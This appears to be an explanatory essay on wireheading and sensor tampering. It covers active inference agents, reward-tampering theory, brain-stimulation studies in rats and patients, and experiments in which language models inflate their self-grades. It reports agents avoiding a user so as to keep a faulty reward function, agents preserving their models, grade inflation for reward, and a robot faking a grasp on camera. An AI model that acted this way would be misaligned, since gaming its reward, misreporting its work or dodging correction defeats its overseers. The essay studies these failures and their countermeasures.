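De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. The method mapped the new right end to the old right end, so the goal kept its meaning, and it split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also has several locally optimal solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs.

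The same procedure could mistranslate the foraging agent's goal. Suppose the old model has the states "fed" and "hungry", and the new one also records whether the sensor is working or altered. When the agent is hungry and its sensor is altered, the sensor always reads "full". In the old model, the probability of that reading is 90 per cent in "fed" and 10 per cent in "hungry". Mapping the new state to "fed" therefore gives a smaller divergence in observations (0.105) than mapping it to "hungry" (2.303). If the alteration soon wears off, the transitions favour "hungry", because the agent will start getting a hungry agent's readings again. If the alteration is permanent, no later reading corrects the mistake. The translation could then assign the value of being fed to a state in which the agent is starving with a stuck sensor.

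De Blanc's method assumes that the agent's set of sensor signals is fixed, so it isn't designed for this case. He lists sensor replacement among the open questions. A modeller who expects the agent to learn about its sensors could avoid the translation by including a sensor state in the model from the start.

### Would the agent protect its model or change it?

The labels an agent's model gives to states may change even if the states stay the same. This matters for belief-based rewards, the version of Hibbard's proposal in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs as input. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that two predictive models can encode the same belief in opposite ways. One might represent 90 per cent confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches from one model to the other and the reward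 function stays the same, the agent gets rewarded for the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

Suppose this happens to the foraging agent that has a sensor state in its model. Its preference is (0.95, 0.05), where the first number is for "fed". If further training swaps the two numbers, the agent in effect prefers to be hungry 95 per cent of the time. The risk over states becomes 1.907 for foraging and 0.021 for tampering, so the agent stops looking for food.

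Further training can cause such a change, and so can the agent itself. Whether the agent has a reason to cause or prevent one depends on how it plans. The paper distinguishes two kinds of planner:

- An agent that considers time-inconsistency predicts that a later version of itself, with a different model, may pursue something else. The paper's claim 8 is that such an agent may have a reason to preserve its predictive model, so that its later actions serve its present goal.
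- An agent that ignores time-inconsistency plans as if its current model will choose all of its future actions. Claim 9 is that such an agent has no reason to influence its later model, either to protect it or to alter it.

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the model, for example, the agent might want to change it to impress them.

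The paper illustrates the difference with a similar problem in which the reward function can change. In a small grid, an agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user corrects the mistake if the agent walks past. An agent that considers time-inconsistency avoids the user, keeps its faulty reward function and collects rocks. An agent that ignores time-inconsistency doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

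This creates a conflict between keeping a stable model and learning a better one. An agent that protects its model might refuse to learn that its sensor can fail if it expects its unchanged reward function to give the wrong rewards under the new model. According to the paper, such an agent could keep its goal by updating the reward function whenever the model changes, but that also requires a correct translation. An agent that ignores the problem will accept harmful changes to its model as well as improvements.

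A standard active inference agent with fixed preferences resembles the agent in claim 9 because it evaluates every future step with its current model. The comparison isn't exact, because many active inference agents also value learning about their own model's parameters, which gives them a reason to change the model. The 2021 paper covers only incentives that arise from reward and leaves goals such as curiosity for later work.

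Under the conditions of claim 9, belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may find and seek out beliefs that the function wrongly treats as success. A stable model helps because it keeps the relation between states and beliefs fixed, so someone can in principle work it out.

### Learning what to want

An agent that learns its preferences from evidence has a reason to alter the evidence so that it appears to want something easy.

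Everitt and Hutter prove that the simplest agent of this kind is no safer than one that maximises reward. The agent believes that there is a true utility function $u$ over states, which someone else knows. In each state that person gives a reward equal to the state's true utility, but the agent may have altered its sensor, so it may receive a different reward, $r$. It starts with a probability $C(u)$ for each possible utility function. (This $C$ isn't the array of preferences in an active inference model.) After reaching state $s$ and receiving $r$, it rules out every function that doesn't give $s$ the value $r$. The value of an action, $V(a)$, is the expected utility of the result, judged by the functions that remain. On average, these functions give the state a utility of

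$$\bar u(s,r)=\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

and the agent averages this over the states and rewards that it expects from the action. All the remaining functions agree that $u(s)=r$, so $\bar u(s,r)$ is just $r$. The value of the action is therefore its expected reward, exactly as for a reward-maximising agent. Learning a utility function has made no difference, because the agent takes any reward it receives, real or faked, as proof that the state was worth that much.

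In a chess example, the agent can either keep the game level or lose it. It considers two utility functions, both of which give a level game 0. The first gives a loss −1, and the agent assigns it a probability of 2/3. The second gives a loss +1, and the agent assigns it a probability of 1/3. The agent does best by losing on purpose and fixing its reward sensor at 1. The reward of 1 rules out the first function, so the agent becomes certain that the second, which favors losing, is correct.

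To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions that satisfy a consistency constraint. For every state an action might lead to, the agent predicts its reward twice, once from its model of the world, including the sensor, as $B(r\mid s)$, and once from its beliefs about the utility function, as $C(r\mid s)$. The action is allowed only if the two predictions match in every such state. In a state where the agent has lost with an altered sensor, its model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only 1/3.

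| Action | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level, working sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, working sensor | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | Not allowed |

The constraint works because it stops the agent from predicting in advance which way an action will push its beliefs about utility. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change your mind about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. They prove that for allowed actions the value reduces to

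$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The reward no longer appears in what the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. The constraint still allows some alterations, such as a sensor stuck on 0 in a level game, because 0 is the reward the agent expected anyway. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent with nothing to gain from tampering won't do it.

The method was tested in a program with ten possible utility functions and 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The reward-maximising agent always chose a sensor that reported the maximum reward. The constrained agent worked out its beliefs about utility from two states in which its sensor was known to be working. Under most settings, the constraint then allowed only actions that left the sensor intact.

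The designer therefore needs a few situations in which the sensor certainly works, but doesn't have to list the ways of tampering or find the sensor state inside an opaque model. The proof covers only one action and one reward. If the candidate utility functions include one that values the reported reward itself, the constraint can't remove it, since faked rewards fit that function as well as real ones do, and the agent may then tamper to satisfy it. The agent also has to know what its utility function refers to, a matching problem that Everitt and Hutter list among their open questions.

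### Preferences learned from habit

Some active inference agents learn their preferences with no outside source of evidence. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent moves around a 3×3 frozen lake, where one square holds a frisbee and another is a hole. The episode ends when the agent reaches either square. The agent starts with no preferences and keeps a tally of the outcomes it experiences. This tally becomes its preference distribution.

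Agents came to prefer the hole or the frisbee, depending on which they happened to reach. In another set of ten simulations, the agent also learned how its observations arise, which at first made every square worth visiting. After five trials it went straight to the hole. The researchers consider this a success because they take the agent's aim to be maintaining a consistent way of behaving, though they acknowledge that a game's designer might disagree. By that standard, an agent that settled into reading "full" from a stuck sensor would be equally successful.

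Learning preferences over states in this way isn't safe either. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) applies the same kind of tally to outcomes or to hidden states, so a famine erodes a preference for being fed just as it erodes a preference for reading "full". If the foraging agent has a sensor state and starts with a tally of 19 "fed" and 1 "hungry", 15 hungry steps lower its preference for being fed to 19/35, or 0.54, even though it correctly believes it is hungry. Tampering without eating scores better than foraging when that preference is below about 0.55.

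The consistency constraint can't repair this rule, because it requires that an action not change the agent's expected preferences, and a tally moves towards whatever the agent expects to experience. With a tally of 19 to 1, one more step of foraging would lower the expected preference for being fed from 0.95 to 0.943, and one step of tampering would lower it to 0.910. Only a policy whose forecast exactly matched the preference would leave it unchanged. Everitt and Hutter's agent learns from someone who knows the true utility function, whereas under the tally, the agent's own behaviour counts as evidence of what it should want.

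Learning from other people restores an outside source of evidence. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) teach an active inference agent its preferences from expert behaviour. If the agent learns from finished recordings before it starts to act, it can't influence the recordings. If it keeps learning while it acts, Everitt and Hutter's argument applies to demonstrations as well as rewards, because an agent that controls its own senses can make the expert appear to want something easy.

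Da Costa and colleagues describe a common compromise in which the modeller fixes a preference for high reward readings and the agent learns which states produce them by counting how often each state and reward occur together. The preference can't drift, but the modeller has to assume that the agent infers its states accurately. A faked reward would mislead this agent, as it would the agent that learned its goal states in the arcade game.

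*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways of learning goals that the agent's own actions can't bias. An agent can treat the user's true reward function as a hidden variable and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent then benefits from informative feedback. However, the designer has to specify how feedback relates to the true reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so can't learn the relation from data. Alternatively, the agent can pursue the goals it would have learned by following a fixed, safe policy. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward function, so it collects diamonds.

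The second method would also work for a foraging agent that learns its preferences by keeping a tally. Suppose the safe policy is to forage with a working sensor. In normal conditions that policy feeds the agent 80 per cent of the time, so its preference for being fed would settle at 0.8 however often it actually tampered. With that preference, foraging scores 0.325 and tampering scores 1.146, so the agent would forage. In a famine, however, the agent would still learn to prefer hunger, because the safe policy would also have left it hungry. The method also requires a model good enough to predict what the agent would have experienced if it had acted differently. Torresan and colleagues compared several kinds of preference specified in advance and left learned preferences to future work.

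## Have animals, people or machines been seen to deceive their own senses?

When given a direct way to produce a reward signal, rats, monkeys, people and language models have all worked for it even though it no longer indicated what it normally does. There is far less evidence that any of them have altered their observations, as the foraging agent does when it fixes its hunger sensor at "full".

Reward signals and observations are easy to confuse because many active inference models treat reward as one more observation. In a brain or a learning program, a reward signal makes the learner more likely to repeat what it has just done, while an observation is evidence the learner uses to work out the state of the world or its body. Like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker, an animal can corrupt its reward signal and still see and hear normally.

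### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The experiments behind the word "wireheading" began with a chance observation. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds implanted an electrode in a rat's brain, put the rat in an open field, and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that the current could act as a reward.

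Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes how later tests worked. A rat in a small box could step on a pedal to send a current of 5 to 100 microamperes into its own brain. The current stopped after half a second at most, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. It never received any other reward for pressing. The pedal lay where a rat would step on it while looking out of the box's only opening, so rats pressed it a little even when it did nothing. With the current on, the rate depended on where the electrode was:

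| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| None (pedal has no effect) | About 25 in the first hour, then 5 or fewer |
| Anterior forebrain | About 200 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | About 3,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, near the interpeduncular nucleus | Up to 7,000 |

Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze to test whether the rats wanted the current or merely pressed out of some compulsion that a small box brought on. Rats running for the current learned the route almost as fast as hungry rats running for food. The first run of each day is the strongest evidence, because the rats hadn't yet had any current that day. That run took more than 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. A compulsion triggered by the last burst of current would not explain this improvement, so the rats were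 running towards something they had learned to expect.

The rats also put up with pain to get the stimulation. In another box, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to reach a second lever, where it could do so three more times. Well-fed rats endured more painful shocks to reach the stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to reach food. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was, in some cases, at least twice as strong as the hunger.

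Whether rats became sated with the stimulation depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then began again at the same rate. Another, with an electrode further forward in the septal area, pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes rats pressing for a day or more until they dropped from exhaustion, and repeats an unpublished account of macaques that refused to let go of the device that delivered the current.

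All of this concerns a reward signal. The current did not act on the rat's eyes, ears or stomach. Olds suggests that it excited the cells that normally produce the rewarding effect of food or sex, so the rat got that effect without either.

The rats are a weaker precedent for sensory tampering than they first appear, because nothing suggests that a rat understood what the pedal did. It may have learned only that the pedal was good to step on, like a feeder that never ran out. The foraging agent that tampers on purpose has a model in which its sensor can be altered, and chooses to alter the sensor. The rats are closer to the agent with no sensor state, which tampers by accident and learns to value the result.

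### Stimulation or food?

The rats in the pedal box had nothing else to press for, so their thousands of presses an hour don't show that they preferred the current to food. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave five hungry rats a choice between the two. One lever gave half a second of stimulation, and the other gave one or two small sugar pellets. They chose five stimulation frequencies for each rat, from the lowest it would work for to one that made it press at 95 per cent of its fastest rate. Each session had 20 practice trials and then 100 free choices.

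The rats did not prefer the stimulation in any of the ten comparisons. They chose a single sugar pellet more often than chance against two of the five frequencies, and a pair of pellets more often than chance against the two weakest. They showed no clear preference in the other six comparisons. They did not eat until they were full and then switch to the stimulation. If anything, they chose sugar more as the session went on.

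Another part of the same study suggests why stimulation looks so powerful when it is the only option. Thirteen other rats chose between two strengths of stimulation, and later between two numbers of sugar pellets. With stimulation, they completed more than 85 per cent of the 200 trials available in an hour and preferred the stronger current throughout. With sugar, they slowed down within the first third of the session and became less choosy. Rats get full on sugar but not on stimulation, so a count of presses over many hours will favour stimulation even if the rat would rather have the sugar at any given moment.

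Five rats is a small sample, and their choices carried little risk, because the experimenters fed them an hour and a half to two hours after each session. The study therefore can't show what a rat would do if pressing for current meant starving.

A study of rhesus monkeys came closer to that. The review *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes it as the first to make animals choose between a drug and something else. The monkeys could take either cocaine injections or food, and had no other source of food. Over eight days they chose cocaine almost exclusively and lost 6 to 10 per cent of their body weight. In later experiments, monkeys chose cocaine more often as the dose rose.

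The monkeys behaved much like the foraging agent with a sharp preference for reading "full", which goes hungry to get that reading. But cocaine also suppresses appetite, so it may have changed how hungry the monkeys felt as well as the reward they received. Eight days is too short to tell whether they would have starved.

### Mice that made themselves hungry

An experiment on mice tests a bodily signal more directly. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* concerns AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that become active when an animal needs food. The researchers gave mice whose AgRP neurons responded to laser light a lever that switched the light on. Pressing it produced a hunger signal in the mouse's brain, whether or not the mouse had eaten.

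Mice that had trained overnight with food in the cage pressed the lever often, and kept pressing after the researchers took the food away. Mice that had the same training without food hardly pressed it, no more than control mice whose neurons didn't respond to the light. The researchers conclude that the hunger signal makes food more rewarding for some time afterwards but isn't rewarding in itself, and that mice come to value the lever after experiencing the signal together with food.

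The foraging agent does the reverse. Its preference for reading "full" is 0.95, so a sensor stuck on "empty" would score ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0, against 0.051 for one stuck on "full". Lower scores are better, so the agent would never choose to feel hungry. The mice did, so a fixed preference for feeling full can't describe what they wanted. A preference for eating tasty food would fit better, since hunger improves the taste, but it doesn't explain why they kept pressing when there was no food, which may have been habit.

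### Patients with a dial

Doctors have implanted similar electrodes in patients. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode implanted in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain. She soon found that it also produced erotic sensations.

Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the paper's account of what followed. At worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial. She continued through episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat, and she often tampered with the device to increase its current. At times she begged her family to limit her access, but each time she soon demanded the device back.

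The measurements in the abstract show that, besides producing pleasure, the current caused weakness and loss of sensation on the woman's left side while it was on. Her verbal abilities also got worse, while her visual and spatial abilities improved. The impairments made her worse off in that respect than Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker.

Erotic sensations are observations as well as rewards. They normally indicate something about the body and its surroundings, but here a wire produced them, which makes this case a closer match for sensory tampering than the rats are. The woman wasn't deceived, though, because she knew where the sensations came from and interfered with the equipment deliberately. In the terms of the foraging example, her model included the sensor state when she turned the dial.

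Her requests for help are hard to reconcile with the simplest active inference agent. That agent judges every future step by one fixed preference, so it has no reason to ask anyone to stop it from doing what scores best. Her behavior looks more like that of an agent that acts on different sets of preferences at different times, as proposed in the LessWrong post about Clippy. It also resembles Sun and Firestone's example of the drinker who asks friends for help.

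Mind Hacks mentions a few other cases. In the early 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported on two people with several electrodes each. In 2005, doctors described a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his stimulator on and off gave him a "morphine like" feeling, which he grew fond of.

Published case reports are a poor guide to how common such behaviour is, because doctors write up the striking cases. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 less unusual patients with implants. Seven had gone through periods of unusually high mood, lasting about two days, after a change in their settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed it and wished it had lasted longer, and two found it a bit too much. Wishing that a good mood would last is much milder than ulcerating a finger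 to prolong it. However, the interviews covered what the patients felt, and don't show what they would have done if they could have adjusted the stimulation themselves without limit.

### Why don't most people wirehead?

Most people never seek out drugs or electrodes, even though they know these could make them feel better than anything in their ordinary lives. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, offers an explanation in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He thinks of the brain as doing model-based reinforcement learning, meaning it learns a model of the world, learns from reward what to value in that model, and uses both to plan.

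In his account, the planner picks the plan it finds most desirable, rather than trying to maximise reward. The things it finds desirable are concepts in its learned model, such as eating candy or seeing a friend. A separate and much simpler process edits these desires. When a reward is larger than predicted from the planner's desires, the process makes whatever the person has in mind at that moment more desirable, and when the reward is smaller, less desirable.

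"My own reward signal" is one of thousands of concepts in a person's mind. It may become somewhat desirable, but so do food, friendship and everything else the person was thinking about when a reward arrived. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, in which someone wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong one, in which they want more reward and care about nothing else. He thinks nearly everybody has the weak drive but hardly anybody has the strong one.

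He gives some reasons why the weak drive stays weak. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that come just before an unexpected reward, the reward itself arrives slightly too late to get much. Also, whatever predicts a reward first keeps the credit, which he calls "finders keepers". A child learns that candy predicts a certain reward. When the adult later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward, the reward is no longer a surprise, so the editing process has nothing to correct and the signals don't become desirable.

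A calculation with made-up numbers shows how this works and how it can fail. If candy gives a reward of 1 and the person already values it at 1, the difference between the reward and the prediction is zero, so learning about brain signals changes nothing. Now suppose a surgeon implants an electrode that gives a reward of 5, and each use closes a fifth of the gap between that reward and the value the person places on using the electrode. Before the first use, that value is 0, however accurately the person can predict how it will feel. After one use it is 1, the same as candy, and after five uses it is about 3.4.

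On Byrnes's account, only experiencing a pleasure, not just knowing about it, produces a craving for it. The published cases fit this account. The woman with the thalamic electrode received it to treat pain, and her compulsion developed after she discovered that it also gave her pleasure. Olds's rats began searching their box eagerly after the first burst of current. But many theories of learning predict that craving follows experience, so these cases don't favor Byrnes's account over those theories.

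Foresight adds some protection. Byrnes points out that people can know their desires may change, and that they sometimes mind this. He wouldn't care if he came to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would care very much if he gradually stopped loving his children. Someone who foresees that a drug would change what they want has a reason to refuse the first dose. Hibbard gives the same reason for avoiding addiction.

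A drive that is weak by Byrnes's definition can still control nearly all of a person's behaviour, because the definition concerns only whether the person has any other desires. The woman with the electrode begged her family to take the device away, so she still cared about other things. Her drive was therefore weak in this sense, yet it took up her whole day.

### Wireheading in small ways

A commenter on the LessWrong post about Clippy objected that most people wirehead a little, all the time, when they cheat their own goals. This is consistent with Byrnes's account, because a weak drive should produce small indulgences.

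People who put saccharin in their coffee deliberately change an observation, the sweetness they taste, without getting the energy it normally indicates. As McMurray and colleagues mention, saccharin can mimic the sweetness of sugar without the effects that follow from eating sugar.

It would be odd to call this a failure, though. The person wants the taste, but also wants fewer calories, which is a preference about the state of their body. Separating the taste from the calories satisfies both preferences. Similarly, pain is useful as evidence of an injury, but once a doctor has found and treated the injury, the person loses little by taking painkillers. Hibbard's agent, too, could leave its delusion box on for three steps out of four and guess just as well.

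These cases differ from the foraging agent's tampering in what the person still knows and wants. The coffee drinker still knows they haven't eaten sugar, and they still eat. They have changed a signal they didn't need, and they accept the drawbacks. Harm comes when the person relies on the signal to look after themselves, or when producing it crowds out everything else.

Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment, is the extreme case, where every experience is false. People's answers are difficult to interpret because someone who refuses to plug in may value contact with the real world, or may just prefer the life they have to an unfamiliar one. Asking people whether they would leave if they were already in the machine helps to separate these motives, since attachment to the familiar would then favour staying.

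If Byrnes is right, someone who has never been in the machine has had no chance to learn to want what it offers. Their refusal would reflect what they value now but would be a poor predictor of what they would choose after an hour inside.

### What this means for an active inference agent

In Byrnes's account, the planner's desires don't match what the reward signal measures. They lag behind the reward, which keeps people from planning to stimulate themselves with an electrode.

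A standard active inference agent with preferences over observations has no such lag, because it scores every plan against its preferred readings. Once its model correctly predicts that an altered sensor will read "full", the plan to alter the sensor scores well, and the agent can choose it without any experience of tampering. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly argued that arguments which assume an agent maximises future reward may not apply to reinforcement learning agents in general, but can apply to planning agents designed to maximise it.

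An active inference agent could start tampering with its sensor only after a delay if it learned from its readings which hidden states to prefer, as the arcade-playing agent of Friston, Parr and colleagues does. Such an agent would leave its sensor alone until it altered it once by accident. It would then begin to prefer having an altered sensor, because that state had produced good readings.

For artificial agents, Byrnes suggests using tools that can read the learned model to find the concept of the reward signal and fix its desirability at neutral. Someone would have to locate the right concept in the model, and a modeller faces the same difficulty when placing a preference on "fed".

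### Wanting without liking

Addiction is the most common case in which people pursue a signal at the expense of their lives. The expected free energy formula has trouble with the fact that people can come to want a drug more without liking it more. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* reviews the theory that repeated use makes the brain's wanting system increasingly responsive to a drug, while the pleasure of taking it stays about the same or declines. The review stresses that there is little evidence that pleasure usually declines, so the gap between wanting and liking comes from growth in wanting.

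The theory isn't an active inference account, and its two quantities, wanting and liking, don't map neatly onto the formula. In the foraging example, the preference distribution alone makes a reading good, and it also determines how hard the agent pursues that reading. A modeller could separate the two by raising the precision parameter, which makes the agent tamper more often without changing its preference for the reading "full". In a loose sense, the agent then wants the reading more without liking it more.

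Precision alone is a poor model of addiction, however, because it sharpens every choice the agent makes, whereas an addicted person's wanting grows for the drug and the things associated with it. A modeller would need to add a separate bias towards drug-taking policies and have that bias grow with use. It would be similar to the bias in Parr and Friston's model, but learned rather than fixed.

Addiction also shows that an accurate model is a limited safeguard. A person addicted to heroin generally knows that the feeling comes from the drug. If they preferred only the feeling, that knowledge would make no difference, just as knowing where its readings come from makes no difference to a foraging agent whose preferences are over those readings.

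### Machines that grade themselves

Computer experiments on this subject have mostly concerned rewards too. Everitt and Hutter tested their consistency constraint in 2016 with a program that included a reward-maximising agent. The agent could have chosen a sensor that reported the true reward, reversed its sign or always reported −3, but it chose one that always reported the maximum, 3. It then received the same reward in every state of the world, so it had no reason to prefer one state to another.

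The program confirmed the algebra, but it didn't test whether an agent would discover tampering, because the agent could go straight to any of the 20 states without penalty and already knew what each sensor setting did. Metoyer's agents provided a closer test, because they had to learn by trial and error what their reset action did.

Africa and Ting studied language models that grade their own work. They begin with a formal condition under which tampering always wins. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward depends only on what it observes. They assume the following:

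- A tampering action $a_w$ gives an expected reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- Every ordinary action gives an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

The agent discounts future rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. An agent that always tampers gets $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest possible return because no reward exceeds 1. An agent that takes one ordinary action first gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ for that step and at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the next step on. The agent that always tampers earns 1 on the first step and does at least as well afterwards, so its return is higher by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is positive.

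Suppose the foraging agent were a reward maximiser that earned 1 for each "full" reading. Even when the agent is fed, its working sensor reads "full" only 90 per cent of the time, so $r_{\text{task}}$ is 0.9 and tampering is always better by at least 0.1. The result has no term for curiosity, so this reward maximiser, unlike the active inference agent, would tamper for any advantage, however small.

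The advantage of tampering depends heavily on the assumption that it is always available, which rules out an agent that starves. With a discount factor of 0.95, tampering forever is worth 20, while foraging forever is worth 14.8 if each step has a 0.74 chance of reading "full". If each step of tampering carried a 5 per cent chance of death, after which the agent earned nothing, tampering forever would be worth only 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.95), or about 10.3. Foraging would then be better, provided that it kept the agent alive.

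To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Training ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the model produced an answer, received a reward, and had its parameters adjusted to make well-rewarded outputs more likely. There were three versions of the training:

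| Version | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward? | Grade minus accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score | No grade |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

The last two versions used the same prompt and differed only in whether the grade counted. When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade counted, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control version. Accuracy here means word overlap with a reference summary, so a summary that scores 0.20 may be decent, but 0.05 is much worse.

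The models in the honest version also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55, although they gained nothing by it. Controlling the reward therefore accounts for the remaining difference of about 0.37. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the models in the honest version barely inflated their grades or even graded themselves too low. With the grade as reward, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20. Africa and Ting suspect that models start inflating grades sooner on vague tasks because the true reward is uncertain there, while a high grade is certain to be rewarded.

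Tampering didn't always stop a model from doing the task. Mistral got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. An agent that can get both rewards has no reason to give up either. The foraging agent with preferences over states similarly eats and disables its sensor in the same step.

This experiment concerns a reward signal, although the formal model describes the grade as an observation that the agent chooses. The models read the same articles and reviews in every version. They didn't need to understand that they were tampering, because a high grade always led to a high reward, so training made high grades more common, much as the current made Olds's rats more likely to press the pedal. The experiment tested only two models of this size, and Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might resist grade inflation, exploit it more subtly, or inflate their grades to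 influence decisions about their deployment even when the grade doesn't affect their reward.

A robot example that they cite comes closer to altering an observation. A system that was supposed to learn to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, so that the object appeared grasped. The robot produced this misleading image through its position alone, without touching the camera. But the image was used to judge the robot's performance, and the robot's own estimate of where its gripper was didn't have to change.

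### Active inference agents

Active inference agents have had little opportunity to tamper with their own senses, because no action could alter those senses in simulations from the rat's maze to the arcade game. These simulations show that agents with either kind of preference can reach their goals, but they do not test the scores calculated for the foraging agent.

A comparison would be most useful in deep active inference, where an agent can prefer either a camera image or a learned state. Mazzaglia and colleagues found that few designers choose images, but it isn't obvious that preferring a learned state would make the agent less likely to tamper with its camera. If a designer obtains the preferred state by showing the network a picture of the goal, a copy of that picture taped over the lens may produce the same state. The agent would distinguish the taped picture from the real goal only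 if its model also kept track of how the image got there.
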